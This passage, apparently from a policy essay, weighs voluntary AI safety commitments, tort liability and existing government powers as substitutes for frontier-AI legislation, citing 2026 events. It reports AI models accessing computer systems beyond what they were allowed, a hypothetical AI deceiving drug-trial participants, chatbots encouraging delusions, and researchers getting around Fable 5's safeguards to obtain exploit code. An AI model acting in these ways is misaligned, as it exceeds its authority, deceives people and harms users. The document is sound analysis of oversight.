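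Nuclear power is a demanding standard for such a young industry, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural. The differences between companies are harder to excuse. A developer that copied the best practices among the 12 frameworks would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The September accord calls for this kind of checking, so it addresses a real weakness, at least in its wording.

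Many of the promises would also be hard to break. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and none scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Several measured their risks relative to their competitors', which would let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to companies internally than to outsiders trying to hold them to account. They scored the companies' documents, not their conduct, which may be better or worse.

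### Dropping a pledge and withholding a model

Anthropic made an unusually clear promise in its first framework, published in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic removed that commitment when it rewrote the framework in February 2026. According to Firstpost, it attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

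Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic defended itself by saying it had learned from more than two years of using the policy. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes regular risk reports and outside review of them. These are useful additions, but a report can describe a danger without obliging anyone to stop.

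Voluntary commitments are hard to judge as a substitute for legislation because companies can easily revise them. Marchant counts this as an advantage of soft law, and the earlier discussion of Anthropic's framework showed how quickly a rigid list of requirements can miss the main risks. But a company can also revise a promise just when keeping it becomes difficult. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks seemed to have weakened over time without clear justification. They noted that without a record of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has sensibly updated a promise or backed away from it. Anthropic helps by publishing marked-up copies of most of its revisions.

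In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its framework under which it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the decision publicly. OpenAI was honest about competition, but the exception lets the least careful developer influence how careful OpenAI is.

Companies have also held back models they could legally have released. OpenAI postponed a model with downloadable weights in July 2025 to run more safety tests, and released it in August. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026, about six weeks after dropping its pledge to pause. Withholding Mythos was a much larger sacrifice than OpenAI's delay, since it was Anthropic's most capable model and rivals were close behind.

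So a company may show restraint it never promised, and may drop a promise before having to act on it. According to CSIS, Mythos crossed a capability threshold that existing voluntary frameworks were not designed to anticipate. That spring, the public was relying on the judgment of Anthropic's managers, who judged well. By contrast, OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models first broke into other organizations' computers, according to New York Times reporting described in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Outsiders learned of those warnings from journalists after the break-ins, rather than through any of the voluntary commitments.

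### When a promise becomes law

Soft law has had more success as a first draft of legislation. CSIS compared nine documents, including state bills, the EU code and the Seoul commitments, and found four measures in all of them: a safety framework, publication of that framework in some form, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Developers had already tried these measures, so legislators could see that they were feasible, and the companies could hardly argue otherwise. This helps the case for waiting, because voluntary practice can lower *L*, the harm and cost under the later statute.

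Legislators also had to add measures that companies had not volunteered. California's law protects whistleblowers, for instance, which the Seoul commitments do not. Where developers fought a measure, such as mandatory outside evaluation in New York, the final text tended to omit it. A statute copied from industry practice can therefore have the same gaps.

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not by itself deter a company from a breach that saved it $50 million, even if the state was certain to find out. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a framework that mostly lists what the company "may consider" doing is almost impossible to violate.

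The law also does not stop a company from weakening its framework; it only requires the company to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. By then it had a separate framework for complying with the California law, so the state probably could never have enforced the pledge. A company can keep its boldest promises out of the document that the state can enforce. Newsom's November proposal that the state set baseline standards would close much of this gap.

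The EU code is stronger than a set of promises because the AI Act backs it. Signatories must give the AI Office a framework that meets criteria set out in the code, so they can't simply lower their own standard. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million. With a one-in-five chance of discovery, that is an expected loss of $60 million, enough to deter the $50 million breach in the earlier example. But regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. The Commission has also had this power only since August 2026, so the code's record is still too short to judge.

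### The threat behind voluntary measures

Some soft law works without a statute, as the stem cell standards do. By contrast, Marchant thought guidelines for self-driving cars, which more than a dozen governments had issued, could work because companies wanted to avoid formal regulation. If frontier AI is like self-driving cars, voluntary measures depend on the possibility that a legislature will act.

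The timing of the American commitments fits this idea. Companies made the 2023 commitments two months after Altman's Senate hearing, and signed the 2026 accord while senators were negotiating a bill that would have let the government block unsafe models. But public alarm could explain both the commitments and the bills. The accord followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had reached systems they were not supposed to access.

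Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pledge is more direct evidence, since it blamed competition and the lack of regulation. But it was asking Congress for regulation at the time, so the explanation was also convenient. Its decision to withhold Mythos points the other way, since Congress had done little on frontier safety for more than a year and the White House opposed new rules. Reputation, the risk of lawsuits and the conscience of employees can restrain a company even when a legislature does nothing, though they restrain some companies much more than others.

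Another weakness of threatening a statute is that it would punish the whole industry for one company's breach. Suppose a new statute would cost each of five developers $100 million, and one of them can save $50 million by breaking a promise. If the breach raises the chance of a statute by 30 percentage points, that company expects to lose $30 million and comes out $20 million ahead, while the five together expect to lose $150 million. The threat deters the company only if its breach raises the chance by more than 50 points, but the industry as a whole is worse off at anything above 10.

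The other four therefore have good reason to police the fifth, and an industry association might help them do it. Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% on the White House commitments, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The gap is encouraging, but membership may explain little of it, because the members are also the biggest developers and have the most to publish and to lose.

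A legislature that rarely passes anything makes the threat weaker still. If a breach raises the chance of a statute by just 10 percentage points, the threat is enough to enforce only promises that cost a company less than $10 million to keep, and pausing a frontier model costs far more than that. The threat also weakens when a statute is far off. Fagan and Khan similarly found that people take fewer precautions when they expect a law to arrive late. In the United States, federal preemption would remove most of the remaining threat, because only state legislatures have turned voluntary practice into law.

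Voluntary commitments are most reliable when companies believe that a legislature could act soon. This is a problem for anyone who cites them in defense of slow legislation, because that defense counts on the legislature not acting soon. Defenders can correctly reply that a threat of legislation can work without being carried out, but someone still has to make the threat. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, on the day of the accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. President Trump called the accord "morally binding." According to its text, however, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start," according to Basu.

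The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies accepted some in December, a month after an election that made federal legislation more likely. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them: an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and minimum internal standards by 31 January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The promise about boards is weaker, since each company only "will aim to" have an independent committee review its compliance by the end of January, according to the White House text quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

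Congress could strengthen these promises without first settling on a complete framework for AI. A short bill could make the accord enforceable against any signatory that misses its deadlines, and leave the others alone. Each company would then answer for its own conduct, which would remove the incentive to free-ride on the rest. The companies have already agreed to the terms, so they would find it hard to call them unworkable. The bill would also have to require some public account of the audit findings, because under the accord the auditors report to the company's own board.

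## Liability as a substitute

People injured by an AI company can sue it even if no legislature has passed a law on AI. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, and victims usually enforce it by suing afterwards. Dickinson's defense of general law relies largely on liability. Like soft law, it could reduce harm while a legislature deliberates, if the prospect of paying makes developers careful.

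### How a claim works

To recover anything for negligence, a plaintiff must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. If an AI agent deleted a hospital's records, the hospital would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of reasonable care, that the developer skipped a precaution a reasonable company would have taken, that the precaution would have saved the records, and how much the loss cost.

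Under product liability, the seller pays if a defect in a product's design, manufacture or warnings injured someone. Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, are suing OpenAI partly on this basis. They argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. A few activities, such as blasting with dynamite, carry strict liability, meaning that whoever does them pays for any resulting harm, however careful they were.

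The prospect of paying can lead a company to the right precautions without a legislature choosing them. In the model that Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out, a strictly liable company picks the spending on care, *x*, that minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*,

where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident and *h* is the harm it would do. Suppose an accident would cost $1 billion.

| Precaution | Cost | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total |
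|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | $20 million | $20 million |
| Standard tests | $5 million | 1% | $10 million | $15 million |
| Extensive tests | $17 million | 0.5% | $5 million | $22 million |

The company runs the standard tests because they give the lowest total cost, which is also the best result for society. The court has to measure only the harm here, while in a negligence case it must also decide that the standard tests were reasonable and the extensive ones excessive.

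Another weakness of negligence is that a company that runs the standard tests owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. If a model would earn $8 million before safety costs, the company will spend $5 million on tests and release it, even if the tested model still imposes $10 million of expected harm on other people. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a court asks whether a driver was speeding or drunk, but never whether the trip was worth the risk. Courts are similarly unlikely to ask whether a company should have released a poorly understood model at all, which is often the most important question for frontier AI.

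Courts also have to decide when a precaution became due. *The Value of Waiting and the Incentives to Take Care* (Bieri 2014) applies option value to this problem. In its example, an $80 smoke scrubber cuts the chance of an accident from 30% to 20% in each of two years, but nobody yet knows how harmful an accident in the second year would be. The total expected cost is $280 if the scrubber is installed now, and $275 if the owner waits a year and installs it only if the harm turns out to be large. A court that overlooked the option of installing it later would compare $280 with the $300 cost of never installing it, and wrongly call the delay negligent. A developer could defend a late safeguard this way, but the example assumes that an accident does not itself close off any options, and a catastrophe would.

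### Shavell's comparison with regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983; journal version 1984) argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

Developers know far more about their models than any agency does, which favors liability. A company that expects to pay for harm will use what it knows to prevent it, and strict liability gives it a reason to look for new precautions. But plaintiffs need some of the same knowledge to prove their claims. A court can order a defendant to hand over documents once a suit has begun, so the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, exaggerates in calling proof of negligence or a defect "an impossible burden" when the evidence is inside a few laboratories.

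The most serious problem with relying on liability for frontier AI is that a company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose that releasing a model carries a one in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected loss to the public is $100 million. A company worth $50 billion can lose no more than $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $5 million. If a safeguard costing $20 million would remove the risk, society should want the company to buy it, but the company would expect to save money by going without it.

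The largest developers are worth more than $50 billion. If the company were worth $500 billion, it would face half of the expected loss, or $50 million, and would buy the safeguard. But most of an AI company's value is expected future profit, which a catastrophe would probably destroy before any victim could collect.

The company may also never be sued. Thieves may have stolen the model, or the developer may have published its weights and lost track of who used them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the victim of an AI-written computer virus may never learn that AI was involved. If victims could trace the harm and win only one time in five, the $5 million in the example would fall to $1 million, a hundredth of the public's expected loss.

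Liability costs less to administer than regulation when accidents are rare. Nobody pays for a lawsuit until someone is hurt, while an agency has to inspect careful and careless developers alike. This advantage shrinks if thousands of people have to prove the same facts in separate courts.

These considerations mostly favor liability for an injury to one ChatGPT user, because the family knows which product was involved and OpenAI can pay. They mostly favor regulation for an engineered epidemic. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack information and injurers can escape paying.

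### Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it, since nobody could collect damages after a large enough catastrophe. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives a hundred people into taking part, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that using such a deceptive system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Divided among the hundred plaintiffs, that would give each another $20 million in punitive damages, which courts add to compensation in order to punish or deter.

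Weil's proposal faces several obstacles in American law. As he acknowledges, plaintiffs normally have to prove malice or recklessness to get punitive damages, and courts dislike awards that are a large multiple of the compensation. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional, and his are 200 times the compensation. In 2007 it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case, who would include most victims of the imagined catastrophe. State courts could drop the recklessness requirement, as Weil suggests, but neither they nor a legislature can change the constitutional limits.

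The jury would also have to estimate a tiny probability. If it chose 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed. Regulators do face the same uncertainty, but they can often require a sensible precaution without estimating the probability of harm.

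The proposal also needs enough small accidents. Weil calculates that with 1,000 of these "warning shots" for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest amount a company and its insurers could pay. If that amount is $50 billion, ten warning shots per catastrophe would cover only $500 billion, and a trillion-dollar catastrophe would require 20. Events in 2026 suggest there may be enough. Four advocacy groups allege in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that AI companies were investigating thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar losses of control. Biological weapons may be different, because a person who uses a model to design a pathogen might cause no small accident first.

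Weil also proposes that legislatures require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. A company that could not persuade an insurer that its model was safe could not release it unless its investors put up the money instead. The insurance has to be compulsory because companies have little reason to insure against losses they could never pay. Weil and Arnold (2025) told California's expert group in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that the requirement also has to come with liability, or the insurer would have nothing to cover.

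Compulsory insurance makes companies more careful if the insurer can see what precautions they take and set premiums accordingly. Shavell shows that if the insurer cannot do this, insurance makes companies less careful, because somebody else will pay. The history of insurance against hacking suggests that AI insurers would often be unable to do it. Schwarcz and Wolff describe how insurers relied on questionnaires that missed technical details, and set most premiums by a customer's revenue or industry. As a result, customers gained little by improving their security. An unexpected wave of ransomware attacks in 2019 and 2020 then led insurers to double or triple many premiums. AI insurers would have even less data, and one flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

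These are strong objections to relying on insurance for catastrophes, but they are weaker for frequent, visible accidents such as self-driving car crashes, which Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to handle reasonably well.

### AI cases in 2025 and 2026

The first important ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came in a case about Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued its developer and Google in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations, and declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output is constitutionally protected speech. The companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, on undisclosed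 terms. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other judges do not have to follow it.

Most courts have not settled whether AI models are products, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute described judges as unsure. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that product liability in California covers tangible products, not services. Plaintiffs can avoid the question by proving negligence, as one did in March 2026, when a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed addictive features that harmed young users.

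The Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025, and many others followed. In February 2026 a San Francisco court brought twelve such cases together for one judge to manage, according to the National Law Review. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who had killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. The ruling addressed whether a similar state case should take priority, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, so it did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

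A suit against OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is closer to the dangers that frontier laws address, because the victims had no relationship with the company and another person shot them. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept that argument broadly, developers will have much less reason to fear a lawsuit when someone uses a model to plan an attack.

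On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states separately sued OpenAI, after Florida had sued in June. The main charge is deception, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states say that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped or failed to discourage people planning suicide or violence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, one of the few claims so far to concern a frontier risk.

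OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants rules for the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The suits resemble earlier ones against Meta, which settled with states in August. Reports of how much that approach won range from $942 million to the $18 billion given in Levy (2026), *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, perhaps because they count different payments, but even the smaller amount is enough for a company to take seriously.

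In November the four advocacy groups asked a California court for an injunction, an order to act or stop acting, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They want the court to intervene before something worse than the summer's break-ins happens. Shavell calls an injunction "privately-initiated regulation," which fits because a judge who granted one would have to choose the companies' precautions for them. The suit would therefore give up the main advantage of liability.

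### From injury to ruling

Rinehart wrote in 2025 that courts were dealing with discrimination by algorithms, "maybe not as fast as some would like." The chatbot cases give a rough measure of how fast courts move.

| Injury or threat | Result | Time from injury |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia's son, February 2024 | Ruling that the app's design is a product, May 2025 | 15 months |
| Garcia's son, February 2024 | Settlement, January 2026 | 22 months |
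| Adam Raine, April 2025 | No decision on liability by November 2026 | 19 months so far |
| Murder-suicide, August 2025 | Ruling that the federal case may proceed, April 2026 | 8 months |
| Alleged stalker using ChatGPT, April 2026 | Order to keep the account blocked | Days |

SB 53 took 12 months from introduction to its first duties, but the liability cases are timed from an injury, so California's SB 243 is a fairer comparison. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets injured people sue. It took effect on 1 January 2026, also 22 months after the death of Garcia's son, so the legislature was as fast as the court. The law applies to every such company doing business in the state, while the settlement binds only those who signed it. Garcia had spoken in favor of the bill, so her lawsuit probably helped it pass.

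Courts act faster than legislatures when a plaintiff can point to a particular person and an immediate threat. A woman who feared an alleged stalker sued OpenAI the day after it suspended his ChatGPT account. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that, according to her lawyer, the judge took less than one business day to act.

Companies may also change course long before a verdict. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of planned improvements for users in distress, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Either bad publicity or fear of damages could explain the timing. But the post came more than four months after Adam Raine died.

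### Whether liability needs new statutes

Ordinary negligence claims need no new law, but Weil acknowledges that his liability proposal does. He doubts that judges could establish strict liability and his punitive damages fast enough case by case, and he wants legislatures to announce the rules early so that companies know what to expect. A defense of slow legislation that relies on Weil's proposal therefore depends on a statute.

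Legislatures can also take liability away. In 2005 Congress protected gun makers from most suits over crimes that others commit with their guns. In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected frontier developers from liability for catastrophes such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish safety reports and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A negligent developer that had published its reports could therefore have owed damages for seriously injuring 99 people but not 100. Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, that summer.

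Some supporters of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws did not want to rely on liability either. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, who thought it too early to apply existing accident law to AI because norms for AI development were still forming. Frazier may be right, but defenders of slow legislation who accept his view cannot count on liability as a substitute.

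The European Union tried to make AI cases easier to win. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Once a victim had proved a relevant fault, courts would also have presumed in some cases that the fault caused the system's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A separate directive, passed in 2024, offers similar help with evidence. It also treats software as a product, a question American courts have not settled. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not.

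In the United States, a disclosure law such as SB 53 can help plaintiffs even though it is not about liability. If a developer promises a test in its published safety framework and then skips it, a plaintiff can use the framework to show the jury that the company itself thought the test necessary. American courts generally treat a company's own rules as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of what reasonable care requires. A plaintiff can also use a rival's framework to show that a better precaution was practical. A company cannot always excuse itself by saying that nobody else took the precaution. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios, which few tugs then carried.

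Anthropic proposed something similar in 2024, when it asked for changes to SB 1047. Under its proposal, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol fell short of best practices in a way that materially contributed to it. Weil objects that the best known practices may not be good enough, and that a developer who followed all of them would then owe nothing.

Liability can also make companies more secretive. Schwarcz and Wolff found that after a cyberattack, lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes keep details of failed safeguards out of the record so that nobody can use them in court. An AI developer facing dozens of lawsuits has the same reason to avoid writing down what went wrong. A law requiring incident reports would counter that incentive and give insurers the data they need to price the risk.

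## Existing government powers as a substitute

Governments can also act on frontier AI through powers they already hold under laws written for other purposes. These powers could reduce the harm done while a legislature deliberates, and some work fast. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used an export law to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two most capable models, and within hours the company had switched both off for everyone.

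### Old laws and new problems

*Old Statutes, New Problems* (Freeman and Spence, 2014) examines what federal agencies do when Congress is too divided to update the laws they enforce. A main example is the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which applied the Clean Air Act of 1970 to climate change. The law required permits for sources that emitted 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. Those thresholds made sense for soot, but a large apartment building can emit that much carbon dioxide, so the EPA raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to 100,000 tons. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not rewrite a number Congress had put in the statute.

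Freeman and Spence thought agencies were better than courts at updating old laws, and that judges had more reason to defer to them while Congress was not legislating. Under a 1984 precedent called *Chevron*, judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable, even if they would have read it differently. But the Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024 with *Loper Bright*. If an agency now claims that "technology" in an old law includes a chatbot's answers, it must persuade the court that this is the best reading.

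The major questions doctrine goes further by requiring an agency that claims power over something of vast economic or political importance to show that Congress clearly granted that power. Postell's *Does the Major Questions Doctrine Get Congress Right?* explains that earlier versions affected only how much judges deferred to an agency, while the current one can decide whether the agency may act at all. In 2022 the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the EPA from pushing electricity generation away from coal. Requiring a federal license for every frontier model would very probably count as a major question too.

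Using old laws this way also raises a democratic objection. The law professors Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker argue that agencies end up using statutes for purposes that the legislators who passed them, and the voters they represented, never imagined. The Regulatory Review's *Institutional Gridlock* (2020) replies that reinterpretation lets policy follow the preferences of people alive today. That reply is weaker when an agency acts in secret, because voters cannot tell what it has done.

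An old law can be a useful stopgap until Congress passes a new one. The legal site Jotwell's review of Freeman and Spence's article describes an example from 1970, when President Nixon used an 1899 ban on dumping refuse in rivers to create a permit system for industrial pollution. A court halted the permits a year later. The stopgap was needed only briefly because Congress was willing to legislate, and it passed the Clean Water Act in 1972.

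### American powers over frontier AI

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, considers whether the US government could track and license frontier AI without new legislation. It concludes that several existing powers could cover part of this, but not all of it.

| Power | What it can compel | How quickly | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
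| Consumer protection | Information; audits or deletion of a model, usually through a settlement | Weeks for information, often years for a case | Most dangers that do not injure consumers |
| Export controls | A license before foreigners get access | The same day | Use by Americans; most published software |
| Defense Production Act | Reports on training and safety tests | About three months in 2023 | Releases, except on an untested reading |
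| Procurement | Safety terms in federal contracts | At the next contract | Companies that do without federal money |
| Sector regulators | Approval or recall of products such as medical devices and cars | Months to years | The general-purpose model behind the product |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits. Rinehart's *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists* cites the FTC's settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid as evidence that existing law works. Rite Aid's face-recognition system had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves, so the case involved injured consumers and a company that had dealt with them. A model used only within the company that developed it has no consumers,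 so the FTC would struggle to order changes to it, though it could still demand information about the model for an industry study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, reaches further inside a company. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI used the act's information-gathering powers to make developers report on the training of their largest models, the security of the weights and safety test results. These duties applied before release, so they covered internal models. Earlier administrations had mostly used the power for one-off industry surveys, and some Republicans questioned whether it could support continuous reporting. Nobody tested this in court before President Trump revoked the order.

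Another section of the act protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. The Institute suggests that developers could use this protection to agree on a pace for larger training runs. That would remove one legal obstacle to slowing down together and would not require a new statute, but the companies would have to want the agreement.

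The Defense Production Act's power to direct scarce materials could in theory let officials deny chips to an unsafe developer. No president has used that power since the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used a related power to increase production of masks and ventilators, which is very different from stopping production. In May 2026, Lawfare reviewed laws that might let a president require vetting of new models and quickly dismissed two emergency statutes, leaving the act as the main candidate.

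Regulators of particular industries know their subjects well, but they can be slow. The federal road safety agency began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, but Tesla did not recall the roughly two million cars affected until December 2023. Such regulators also have nothing to approve or recall until somebody builds a model into a product in their field.

Procurement can give the government strong influence over AI companies because it is such a large customer. Courts let the president attach conditions to contracts if the conditions are reasonably related to economical and efficient purchasing, and these could probably include safety tests. The Trump administration used its buying power differently when it labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over the use of AI in warfare and mass surveillance. It told federal agencies to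 stop using Anthropic's products permanently and barred defense contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The court called the government's record "slim," and in August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic unlawful. She wrote that invoking national security was not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics," according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The ruling came six months after the designation, which Lin had temporarily blocked in the meantime. A second case, over a different rule the Pentagon was using for the same purpose, was still before an appeals court, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against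 Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That court had declined in April to pause the designation.

### The export directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards against hacking and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government.

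Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required a license before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model. The legal definition of a foreign person excludes lawful permanent residents, although CSIS describes the order as blocking non-US citizens. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off Americans too.

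The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. Commerce has often sent such letters to stop particular sales of chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a Commerce regulation that lets the department require a license where an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. That regulation names particular countries,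 but the letter covered people from all countries, which is a problem for the second ground.

A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not, because the user sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department itself advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was generally not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

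Commerce could reply that access gives away some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Commerce could also treat particular answers as controlled technology if they helped someone build a controlled hacking tool. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the authority plausible but points out that a ban on all foreign use would then depend on whether Anthropic's filters really failed.

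No judge settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The case would have been difficult anyway, because the 2018 act exempts Commerce from the law people normally use to challenge agency decisions. A plaintiff has to argue instead that officials plainly exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. *Loper Bright* therefore offers less protection here than it would against an ordinary regulation.

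In a letter of 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, including Jay Obernolte, asked Lutnick for his evidence and his criteria for lifting the order. They also asked whether Commerce had skipped the consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. Rep. Liccardo's office published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

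On 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos for more than 100 US institutions and for Anthropic's foreign staff, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) notes that Commerce kept the right to restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke those promises or circumstances changed.

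### Whether the directive reduced any danger

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, argued that the flaw could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness." Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

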